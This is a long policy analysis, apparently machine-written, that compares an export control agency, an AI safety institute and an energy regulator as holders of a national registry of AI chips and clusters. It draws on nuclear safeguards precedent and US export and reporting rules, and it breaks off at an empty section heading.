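# Who should hold a national compute registry: export control agency, AI safety institute or energy regulator

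## What a national compute registry records and what its holder does

A national compute registry is a government record of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and of the sites where those chips operate together. It lists the chips' types, locations, owners and operators. Three public bodies could plausibly keep it: the agency that controls chip exports, the government institute that tests AI models for safety, and the energy authorities that can see how much electricity a data center draws.

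### From chip to data center

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and running it means using the finished model. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or closely related processors, and Nvidia's H100 has become the standard for comparing them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one "H100-equivalent" as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

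Operators mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and connect the servers with fast cables so that the chips can work on one task. A group of AI chips networked this way in one place is called a cluster. A data center is the building or campus that houses clusters, with their power supply and cooling. One data center may hold several clusters belonging to different companies, alongside servers that have nothing to do with AI. A list of data centers therefore does not show who controls the chips inside them.

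How large a cluster must be to warrant government attention is a policy choice, and proposals differ enormously. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, and count chips at separate sites together if a fast enough link joins them. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than six thousand times the threshold Scher and colleagues propose.

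### Why governments might want the record

Export enforcement is the most immediate reason. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China and some other countries, but a license governs a sale, and chips can change hands again afterwards. The controls depend on someone being able to check the end user after the sale and notice diversion through third countries, and Ansari points out that they provide neither ability. A company can also rent chips it never possesses, which makes enforcement harder. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency in the US Department of Commerce, issued a rule on remote access to American chips through data centers in third countries. To apply a rule like that, officials need to know where the chips are, who runs them and for whom.

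A registry could also support domestic oversight of large training runs. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The American executive order required reports on large runs and large clusters until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Ansari finds that authorities in all three places depend on compute figures supplied by the companies. A registry would show whether a company controls enough chips to have carried out a training run, though it would not measure the run itself. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use (8-bit arithmetic, chips at half their top speed), a thousand H100s would pass the EU threshold in about four months. A cluster of that size would have been too small to require reporting under the American order.

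A registry could also help verify international agreements, since a state that limits its own AI development will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the uses of compute that a state declares from making sure there are no others, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. For hidden data centers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for the buildings, because the buildings may be hard to spot, new training methods let scattered sites act as one, and thechip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Most treaty designers seem to agree, as seven of the eight detailed proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) included a registry of chip locations.

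Delay makes any of these aims harder to achieve. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that once chips have spread to many small owners, governments will find it much harder to bring them back under control, and that states should identify existing stockpiles now.

### The fields of a useful record

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for a record of the location, type and quantity of the chips in each covered cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, updated at least every 90 days. A national registry needs more than this because it has to link each chip to a person or company against whom the law can be enforced.

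| Field | What the entry holds | Why the holder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | Maker, type, speed in H100-equivalents | Settles whether the rules cover the chip |
| Unique identifier | Serial number or a stronger electronic identity | Ties one physical chip to one entry |
| Owner | Legal owner and whoever controls that owner | Fixes who must declare and who pays a penalty |
| Operator | The company that runs the chips day to day | Often differs from the owner |
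| Location | Site, building and hall | Tells an inspector where to go |
| Transfers | Date, sender, receiver, destination | Keeps the chain of custody unbroken |
| Retirement | Date and proof of destruction | Stops "scrapped" chips from returning to use |
| Cluster capacity | Sum of the chips' speeds | Allows comparison with legal thresholds |
| Networking | Link speeds within the cluster and to other sites | Shows whether the chips can work as one |
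| Power | Maximum and typical draw in megawatts | Gives an outside check on the chip count |

Chips are easier to identify than one might expect. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* notes that manufacturers already tag advanced chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, and that fewer than two dozen plants in the world can make them. But serial numbers can be copied, and Ansari lists identities built into the silicon as a technique that needs more research.

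Owner and location have to be separate fields because knowing one does not tell you the other. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch's catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips. The power field helps check declared chip counts. About 10,000 H100-equivalents draw some 10 megawatts, so the registry holder would have reason to question a site that declares 2,000 chips and draws 10 megawatts.

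### Neighboring records

A chip registry, in the narrow sense, tracks individual chips from manufacture to disposal. A cluster registry lists installations above a certain size and does not need serial numbers. The reports required under the 2023 order were of this type. A compute registry combines the two, so that the chips recorded in a declared cluster add up to its declared capacity.

A registry of AI models is different from a compute registry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of frontier models. Before releasing a model, its developer would report the model's size, the compute and data used in training, a broad description of its design, and the results of safety tests. Developers would confirm or revise each entry twice a year. The entries would include general information about the hardware, but no one could use them to locate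 the chips after training ended.

A usage log is the most intrusive kind of record. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips have been doing and a verifier tests the record, for instance by rerunning some of the work on trusted machines. The data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Because the verifier must know how many chips there are, a usage log depends on a chip registry. A chip registry does not depend on a usage log, so the holder of a compute registry never has to see a customer's code, data or models.

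### One sale of chips, followed through the registry

The registry holder is the public body legally responsible for the registry. Its tasks are to define what the registry covers, compel declarations, check them, correct errors, protect secrets, share entries with other agencies and, if there is a treaty, answer to an international inspector. A hypothetical sale shows what each task involves. A large cloud company sells 1,024 used H100s, in 128 servers, to a smaller firm that will install them in a rented hall in another state.

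The holder must first decide whether a sale like this has to be reported. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover it, but the threshold in the 2023 order would not. The rule also has to add up purchases by the same buyer, because otherwise a buyer who wanted to avoid reporting could take the same chips in 69 lots of 15 or fewer.

The registry also records declarations, which are reports that an owner or operator must by law make to the holder. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for notice 14 days before any transfer. A 2024 proposal with Cambridge co-authors, covered by eeNews Europe, would have chip producers, sellers and resellers report all transfers to an international registry. The holder of a national registry should get reports from both the buyer and the seller so that it can compare them. It also needs a penalty for failing to report, or the firms with the most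 to hide won't do so.

The holder starts with a desk check called reconciliation, which means comparing independent records of the same chips and explaining every difference. It compares the seller's list with the buyer's, and both with the manufacturer's sales records and the power supply of the new data hall. If the seller lists 1,024 chips and the buyer lists 1,016, for example, the holder has to account for a missing eight-chip server.

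Paper cannot show that the other chips are really in the hall, so at some point an inspector has to go and look. The inspector picks serial numbers at random from the list and asks the operator to produce those chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for how many to pick. If *M* chips out of *N* are missing and the inspector wants a probability *p* of discovering it, the sample is

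log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*).

To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that 100 of 1,024 chips are missing, the inspector needs to examine 23. If only 10 are missing, the inspector needs to examine 235. Because small diversions take so many spot checks to detect, the holder also needs the paper trail.

The missing server had gone back to the manufacturer for repair. The holder corrects the entry but keeps the old version, along with the date and reason for the change, so that a later investigator can tell an honest mistake from a pattern of misreporting. If nobody had been able to explain the gap, the case would have gone to enforcement officers.

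A competitor could use a registry entry to learn how much computing power the buyer has, and a thief or saboteur could use it to find the hardware. The holder therefore has to restrict who can read entries and log who does. Other agencies have legitimate needs, but most are narrow. Export officials need to know whether a foreign company controls the buyer, while grid planners need the power demand in megawatts but not the serial numbers. The holder can give each agency the fields it needs and withhold the rest.

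### National books, international inspectors

The last of these tasks has a working precedent in nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that each of these states must also run its own "state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material" and report from it to the agency. Operators of nuclear plants answer first to their own government. In the United States, which has its own safeguards agreement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to report promptly any sign of lost or stolen material and sets penalties for those who do not.

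To check the national accounts, the inspectors then count fuel assemblies, rods and containers of powder, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the state's declarations and the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Chips should be easier to count than uranium powder, but they are also much easier to move.

Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards, but the system repeatedly missed facilities that states had kept secret. The IAEA investigated such sites in four countries, and in three of them the lead came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. A compute registry would also miss undeclared facilities, so its holder would need outside tips and the authority to follow them up.

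In an appendix, Baker sets out a state's obligations under a comparable treaty on chips, to test feasibility and explicitly not to suggest policy. The state would have to give an international organization up-to-date information on the existence, locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. It would have to ensure that the chips have certain design features, including the identifier. It would also have to keep data-center-grade chips in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction sites, except for limited time in transit. The aim is to detect very large numbers of missing chips, so losing an occasional server would not be a violation.

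Baker's list of what a state must report does not include owners and operators. That makes sense for a treaty, under which the state is responsible for everything on its territory, but the state can meet that responsibility only if some domestic agency knows whom to ask.

### Who would keep the books

No country is publicly known to keep a full registry of this kind. In the United States, several agencies hold parts of the information. BIS handles export licenses and, in 2024, proposed regular reports on large clusters. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, has begun to survey data centers about their electricity use. The US AI safety institute, now called CAISI, tests models trained on the largest clusters. In a 2024 framework for AI oversight, a group of senators listed several bodies that could do the work but didn't choose one.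 Any of the three agencies would start with part of the record and have to get the rest from companies and the other agencies.

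## Independence, enforcement reach and expertise as tests of a holder

An agency's independence, enforcement reach and expertise are better tests of whether it should hold the registry than the data it has today. A legislature can order other agencies to give the holder their data, but it is harder to change whom an agency answers to, whom it can compel and what its staff know how to do.

A registry holder is independent if it can record and report facts without direction from industry or politicians, and without pressure from a conflicting mission within the same agency. Elected officials still set policy. For example, a minister may limit the registry to clusters above 1,000 chips, but may not order the holder to record a cluster of 1,100 chips as having 900.

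Enforcement reach means the persons, places and transactions over which an agency can compel information, inspect and punish. Expertise is the ability to judge whether a declaration about chips and clusters is complete and plausible. Independence, enforcement reach and expertise are too broad to grade directly, but each breaks down into questions that a reader can answer from statutes, budgets and staff lists.

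| Test | Part | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | From the industry recorded | Who funds the agency? Where do its staff come from, and where do they go next? |
| Independence | From political direction | Who can dismiss its head? Can a minister change an entry? |
| Independence | From another mission | Do the record keepers answer to officials who promote the industry? |
| Enforcement reach | Persons | Does the law cover owners, operators, resellers, landlords and public bodies? |
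| Enforcement reach | Transactions | Does it cover domestic sales and leases, or only those that cross a border? |
| Enforcement reach | Documents | Can the agency demand invoices and serial number lists? |
| Enforcement reach | Entry | Can its inspectors enter a data hall, and how soon? |
| Enforcement reach | Penalties | How large is the maximum fine next to the value of the chips? |
| Expertise | Chips and clusters | Can staff tell when a declared chip count does not fit the site? |
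| Expertise | Auditing | Have they reconciled large inventories before? |
| Expertise | Secrets | Do they have secure systems and a clean record on leaks? |

The hypothetical sale of 1,024 used H100s shows why the parts need separate answers. Buyer and seller are in the same country, so an agency with authority only over exports would not hear of it. The chips go into a rented hall, so the registry holder would need the power to enter a landlord's property. New, the chips would cost about $32 million at the price Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty. A maximum fine of $300,000 would be less than 1 percent of that, and a firm could treat it as a business expense.

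Checking the registry also requires two kinds of expertise, and an agency may well have only one. It takes an engineer to notice that a site draws too much power for its declared chips, and an auditor to notice that two companies have declared the same serial numbers.

### What the IAEA asks of a national authority

Nuclear safeguards offer a standard for comparison. Under the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), a state must assign its safeguards duties, and the legal authority to perform them, to an independent national authority. This body reports to the IAEA, controls all nuclear activities in the country and gives IAEA inspectors access to the places they need to see. It must check that plant operators' figures are correct and complete before forwarding them.

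The IAEA's non-binding *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) goes into more detail on independence. At a minimum, the authority should not run the plants it oversees. It should also sit high enough in government to use its independence, which in a country with nuclear facilities might mean the prime minister's office or parliament. The IAEA adds that the rules for appointing and dismissing the authority's leaders, its technical ability and the reliability of its budget all affect its independence.

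Two of the guide's examples, both from unnamed countries, resemble the choice of a registry holder. One country moved its authority from the Ministry of Trade and Energy to the Ministry of Environment because of links to the nuclear industry. In the other, the government cannot dismiss the authority's director general, who reports to parliament every year. The second arrangement probably gives stronger protection, since placing an authority in the prime minister's office, for example, shields it from the trade minister but hardly from the prime minister.

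The IAEA asks that the authority have jurisdiction over the whole territory and every person or organization, public or private, whose activities the rules cover. Penalties should rise with the severity of the offense. A minor violation brings a warning letter, then an order to correct it, then fines and finally court action, while a serious one can lead to immediate loss of the operator's license. The authority may also need to get warrants quickly for short-notice inspections.

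Not all of this carries over to chips. Nuclear operators need a license to hold their material, and the threat of losing that license gives the authority much of its power. Owning a GPU requires no license, so a registry holder would have to rely on fines and prosecution unless lawmakers made registration a condition of running a large cluster.

In a survey of five countries, the IAEA found only two to five operational staff doing safeguards work in each. One country had eight facilities and about 21,000 batches of material on record. Its five staff were all authorized to inspect and spent about 60 percent of their time on safeguards. Another country had two staff, neither of whom could carry out a domestic inspection. Operators do most of the counting in this system and the IAEA checks it afterwards, so a chip registry without an international inspectorate would need more people per site.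 The United States also has millions of chips to record. Still, good company records save the agency a lot of work.

### The agency that promoted what it regulated

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) shows what can happen when one agency has conflicting missions. In 1954 Congress told it both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The AEC also developed and produced nuclear weapons, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. It tried to write safety rules that would protect the public without holding back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it.

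The AEC's budget reflected the conflict between regulating the nuclear industry and developing civilian reactors. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the Senate's bill, shows that regulation received $9 million of the combined $239 million for both in fiscal year 1969, or 3.8 percent. By 1974 its share had grown to 14 percent. The regulators had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion. The commissioners also spent so much time on development that they left daily regulation to a director below them.

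According to the same report, an internal AEC study had judged the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft. One reason was that the regulatory staff gave this work lower priority than reactor safety. Keeping track of the material had lost out to another regulatory task, so removing the AEC's role in promoting nuclear power would not have been enough to fix the problem. A compute registry could be neglected in the same way if it were a side job in an agency whose leaders care more about something else.

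The Senate Committee on Government Operations therefore went further than separating the two missions. It wanted a bipartisan commission confirmed by the Senate, with a bureau for nuclear materials security equal in rank to the one for reactor safety. The original bill would have left the new regulator dependent on the development agency's researchers or outside contractors. The committee gave the regulator its own research staff and guaranteed it access to the development agency's information and laboratories.

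President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975. Nuclear development went to a separate agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. In *Atomic Fission*, Wellock and Boyle (2025) follow the NRC and the Department of Energy into the early 1980s, when both survived efforts to dismantle them.

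The first severe judgment of the split came after March 1979, when an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted about half of a reactor's core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it did not put overall safety first. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still geared to supporting a growing industry. The NRC could label a safety problem that affected several plants "generic" and license an individual plant without resolving it.

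Twenty years later, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving in to the industry for nearly two decades while significant safety problems went unrepaired. That is an advocate's judgment, but it agrees with what the presidential commission had found from the inside.

Political pressure also continued after the split. Congress passed a law to reform the NRC in 2024, and President Trump followed with an executive order. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues credit the current reforms with gains in efficiency but warn that poorly targeted changes could undermine the NRC's independence.

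The 1974 act removed the formal conflict between promotion and regulation, but it could not stop a regulator from sympathizing with the companies whose applications it spent its time reviewing, and it left the agency open to pressure from presidents. These three threats to independence therefore need separate checks. The Department of Commerce, which houses BIS, also promotes American exports, but moving a registry out of Commerce would remove only that conflict. But a holder that issued no licenses would escape some of the pressure on the NRC, since no company would be waiting for its permission to build.

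### Candor against punishment

Some of these qualities are hard to combine. A statistics agency gets candid answers by promising not to use them against respondents, and confidentiality law allows the EIA to make that promise in some of its surveys. An enforcement agency can punish false answers, but it also gives some owners a reason to lie.

A little arithmetic shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose a company has moved chips illegally and would pay a fine *V* if it declared them truthfully. If it hides them, the agency finds out with probability *p* and then collects *V* plus a further penalty *F* for the false declaration. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth if

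*V* < *p*(*V* + *F*), which means *F* > *V*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

Suppose a company would be fined $10 million if it reported truthfully, and a lie has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. The added penalty for lying must then exceed $90 million to deter it. If the chance of discovery rises to 50 percent, any added penalty above $10 million is enough. These figures are only illustrative, since real companies also worry about prison and reputation, but they show why an enforcer with large penalties and few inspectors may collect worse data than a statistical agency with neither.

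The statistician's promise also limits enforcement. If the statistical agency's staff discovered that 100 of the 1,024 chips were missing, they could correct the national total but could not tell enforcement officers whose chips had gone. That is acceptable if the government only wants to know how much computing power the country has, but not if it wants to catch smugglers. The government can reduce this conflict between confidentiality and enforcement by forgiving honest errors that companies report themselves. It can also keep entries from competitors, since most law-abiding owners worry about competitors seeing them, but neither measure resolves the conflict for owners with something to hide.

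### Knowledge and capture

Expertise and independence can also conflict. The people who know most about large clusters tend to work for the companies that run them or make their chips. An agency that hires from those companies learns quickly what a plausible declaration looks like. But it is also more likely to end up serving the companies it is supposed to check (regulatory capture), particularly if its staff hope to go back to them.

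Independence also depends on expertise, because an official who cannot judge a company's explanation for a missing server has to accept it. The IAEA therefore lists technical ability among the factors that affect independence. It accepts that regulators may recruit from industry, and it suggests that countries short of experts use foreign specialists or recent retirees from other countries' authorities. It also wants permanent staff to acquire the knowledge. In one of its examples, the regulator pays for a new recruit's graduate degree, and the recruit must stay for twice as long as the degree took. The Senate committee had the same concern in 1974 when it insisted on in-house researchers for the NRC.

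If no minister can direct an agency, there may be no one to correct its mistakes. The IAEA recommends annual reports and outside audits with published findings. The auditors of a chip registry could publish totals and error rates but would have to keep locations secret. Foreign reviewers could also help. Since 2004, the IAEA has run a service that organizes peer reviews of national safeguards systems at a state's request (IAEA, 2021).

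### Two hypothetical holders

A holder can pass the tests of expertise and enforcement reach but fail on independence. For example, it might have excellent engineers and the power to enter any data center in the country, but its head might obey a minister's order to leave out a favored firm's cluster of 20,000 chips. It would then fail on independence even if every other entry were accurate.

The damage extends beyond the one entry because the manufacturer's sales records now show 20,000 more chips than the registry. The holder has to invent an explanation or remove the record of the sale as well. If someone then smuggles 500 chips out of the country, the loss can go unnoticed because nobody is allowed to investigate the discrepancy.

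Before choosing a holder, a government can check whether the holder's head could refuse a minister's private instruction to leave a cluster out of the registry. That depends on secure tenure, a law that bars such exemptions, and auditors who can see the manufacturer's records directly. A published rule exempting a whole class of clusters might be bad policy, but it would not violate the holder's independence, because everyone could see what the registry left out. Military clusters could go into a classified register, with their total still counted in the national figures.

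A registry holder could pass all three tests and still be unable to prove to outsiders that its records are accurate. It might have a correct entry for every chip, freedom from interference, first-rate staff, and the power to search premises and impose heavy fines, but be forbidden by a secrecy law to show any entry to an outsider. If a treaty inspector asked to pick 23 serial numbers at random and see those chips, the holder could only assure the inspector that its records were accurate.

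This holder passes every part of the three tests in the table, but it can't do one of the jobs a registry exists for. Under the model safeguards agreement quoted in the IAEA's guidance, a state must keep its accounts so that the agency can verify their findings. The test of enforcement reach must therefore also cover whether the holder may pass a record to the people who have to act on it and take them to the chips.

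The inspector's access can be limited. National nuclear authorities keep more detailed records than they send to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a registry law could let an inspector visit the holder's premises to read serial numbers and locations without taking copies or learning who rents the machines. A legislature could fix the second holder's problem with a short amendment, but fixing the first's would require a new relationship with its minister.

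## The export control agency

BIS could probably start soonest of the three candidates. Its supporters can argue that it already has much of the data, can compel companies to answer and punish them for lying, and has collected industry declarations under two arms control treaties. Each of these arguments has some merit, but most of BIS's data and its heaviest penalties concern chips that leave the United States or are transferred abroad, while most of the world's large AI clusters are inside the country.

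Before the 2024 election, two organizations proposed that BIS hold a compute registry. Convergence Analysis, a research group, wanted BIS to register high-end chips when they are made and record later transfers. It expected registration at manufacture to be easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market and BIS would deal with only two or three vendors. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) asked for a registry of large clusters inside the United States, down to the individual GPU. Chipmakers would report large purchases and check who the buyers were, covered companies would report resales, and cloud providers would report the types and numbers of chips in their data centers. BIS could then compare the reports. Both proposals depended on new reporting duties, because the forms BIS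 already receives would not fill a registry.

### What export paperwork records

A company that needs permission to export AI chips applies to BIS for a license. It lists the buyer, any intermediaries, the end user, the type and number of chips, their value and their intended use. BIS passes the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy for review. The file is a good record of who meant to buy what, but it doesn't reliably show where the chips are, because the exporter may ship fewer than the license allows, or none.

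Some sales qualify for a license exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet certain conditions. Most exceptions require no contact with BIS, but a few require a notice. Under an exception that BIS created in October 2023, exporters of certain less powerful AI chips had to notify the agency 25 days before shipping, with details of the parties and the product. BIS then had a short time to object. A notice therefore gives BIS less control over a sale than a license application does, but nearly as good a record of it.

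An export filing comes closest to showing that a shipment took place. The exporter enters the recipient, destination country, date, value, quantity and any license number into a database run by the customs service and the Census Bureau, which BIS can consult. Filings cover only goods leaving the United States. Contract manufacturers assemble many AI servers in Taiwan and Mexico, and a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia produces no American export filing, even when American export rules apply to it.

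Suppose BIS licenses the sale of 10,000 chips to a cloud company in Malaysia. The exporter ships 3,000 from California and 4,000 from Taiwan, and the buyer cancels the rest. BIS then has a license for 10,000 chips and an export filing for 3,000, although 7,000 are in Malaysia. BIS could get the right number by asking for the seller's shipping records, which exporters have to keep for five years. But neither the license nor the filing routinely lists serial numbers, so if 500 chips were later found in another country, BIS could not tell from its own files that they came from this sale.

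### Chips that never need a license

A sale of chips between two American companies for use in the United States, such as the hypothetical sale of 1,024 used H100s, requires no export license. BIS would also have no reason to hear about an American cloud company's purchase of 100,000 new chips for a data center in Texas.

Chips that a cloud company designs for itself are even harder to follow through sales records. Google and Amazon design AI chips, have contract manufacturers make them, and install them in their own data centers. Chips shipped from Taiwan to the United States are imports. Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that most chip designers other than Nvidia and AMD rented out their chips through the cloud instead of selling them. A customer in another country can use such a chip without anyone exporting it.

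Before November 2026, renting out exported chips did not by itself require a license either. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not legally have bought.

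### The November 2026 rule

BIS narrowed that gap with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, while the public still had 60 days to comment. Johnson reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior notice and comment (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the text of the rule, uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, in line with an executive order on terminology.

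The main new control applies to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo. These countries include China, and the rule also covers companies from Macau. Coverage depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is covered. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a license if they know the chips will go to such a data center. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a license.

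The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them cross the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the capacity of data centers that share work as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. An operator who rented a Chinese customer 750 H100s at each of two unconnected sites would stay below the threshold at both, and BIS might never learn of either rental.

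The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction to BIS. According to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に 中国系企業に計算力を貸す海外拠点は許可制* (2026), a Japanese news report, the exporter must give the names, addresses and telephone numbers of all parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, and the product's name, classification and TPP.

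| Part of the rule | Who files | What BIS learns | What BIS may still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas data centers with customers from embargoed countries | The exporter, or the owner or operator if the use changes later | The data center, the customer and the planned use | Anything about sites below the threshold or without such customers |
| Sales to the five countries | The exporter | The buyer, the destination, the type and number of chips | Where the chips go after delivery |
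| Sales to US-headquartered buyers in the five countries | The exporter or whoever transfers the chips | All parties and their parents, the destination, the product and its TPP | Later moves, and who rents the chips |

The reports on US-headquartered buyers most resemble registry entries. They cover ordinary sales to companies not suspected of wrongdoing, and they link the chips to an owner and that owner's parent company. However, 日本時事新聞 does not list serial numbers among the reports' contents, and a report on a sale is not automatically updated.

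BIS expects the rule to produce about 970 more reports a year, which would take companies a total of 440 hours and cost them $16,720, or an average of 27 minutes and $17 per report. An employee can fill in a form in that time but cannot count the chips in a data hall, so BIS evidently plans to collect sales information rather than inventories.

The most useful information the rule generates may never reach BIS. Data center operators have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly. They also need to know whom those customers are working for, because a customer from an unrestricted country is covered if the operator knows the customer is training a model for a Chinese company. This gives operators a reason to keep customer files that a registry holder would want. BIS can ask for the files in an investigation, but the rule doesn't require operators to submit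 them all.

Operators that only run "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for online shops and social networks, do not need a license if they report. Operators already serving covered customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, so the rule has produced few records as of December 2026. Some companies may drop Chinese customers to avoid the paperwork.

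### Two laws with different reach

The argument that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can compel and punish holds for exports. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and "in-country" transfers (those within a foreign country), as BIS's *Extension of Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out. A company in Ohio that sells chips to one in Virginia for use there does none of these.

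The act has strong enforcement provisions for the activities it covers. BIS can demand records, issue subpoenas and visit foreign buyers to check on shipments. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value or a fixed amount, which the act set at $300,000 and inflation adjustments had raised to about $375,000 by 2025. An illegal export of chips worth $32 million could therefore bring a fine of $64 million. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison and criminal fines of up to $1 million. BIS can also bar a company from trading in American goods covered by the export rules, which may be worse than any fine for a firm that depends on American chips.

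BIS has turned to the Defense Production Act to reach clusters inside the United States. The act is a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. To administer it, the president may also require reports from "any person" and inspect that person's records, premises or property. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS. BIS has long used it to survey industries that matter to the military. The bureau presented its AI proposal as a continuation of that work in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

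Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on large AI models and computing clusters. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified, and in September it proposed regular reporting. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would require a company to notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same requirement would apply to acquiring a cluster above the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but the proposal raised the order's threshold for network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

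After a notification, BIS would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to reply. It would then have 14 days to complete a partial answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. This rule was much closer to a system of registry declarations than the November 2026 rule is, because BIS could keep asking questions until the answers made sense.

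As a compute registry, however, the proposal had two weaknesses. It focused on models, and it did not require a list of individual chips. The executive order called for the location and total computing power of each cluster, but BIS's follow-up questions had to cover training, the security and ownership of model weights (a model's learned numbers), safety tests and other risks.

The other was the threshold, which was about a hundred times the capacity of the hypothetical buyer's 1,024 H100s. The Future of Life Institute used the order's threshold in its own proposal but suggested in a footnote that a tenth of it might be more appropriate. A cluster at the threshold could complete a 10^26-operation training run in 11 days, and one a tenth as fast would need about four months.

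BIS never finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as not enacted, based on a copy from that November. Two months later President Trump revoked the order that had required the rule. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later administration could revive the reporting requirement without a new law. But Congress has to renew the relevant part of the act every few years, while a registry is supposed to last for decades.

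A company could also argue in court that the reporting requirements have too little to do with defense production. BIS could defend the requirement for clusters fairly well, since the act expressly allows studies of American industry's capacity to support national defense, and computing capacity is an obvious subject for one. It would be harder to justify requiring companies to report the results of safety tests on commercial models.

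The penalties are also much weaker. Willfully refusing to report under the Defense Production Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A $10,000 fine would hardly deter a company that stood to lose $10 million by declaring its chips truthfully. The prison term might worry its executives, and prosecutors could add charges for false statements, but BIS could not collect a fine without a conviction. A domestic registry would need civil fines proportional to the chips' value, like those under the export law.

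The Defense Production Act prohibits BIS from disclosing confidential answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. That would reassure companies, but Congress would have to write an exception before BIS could show an entry to a treaty inspector without a decision by the president.

### Declarations for two treaties

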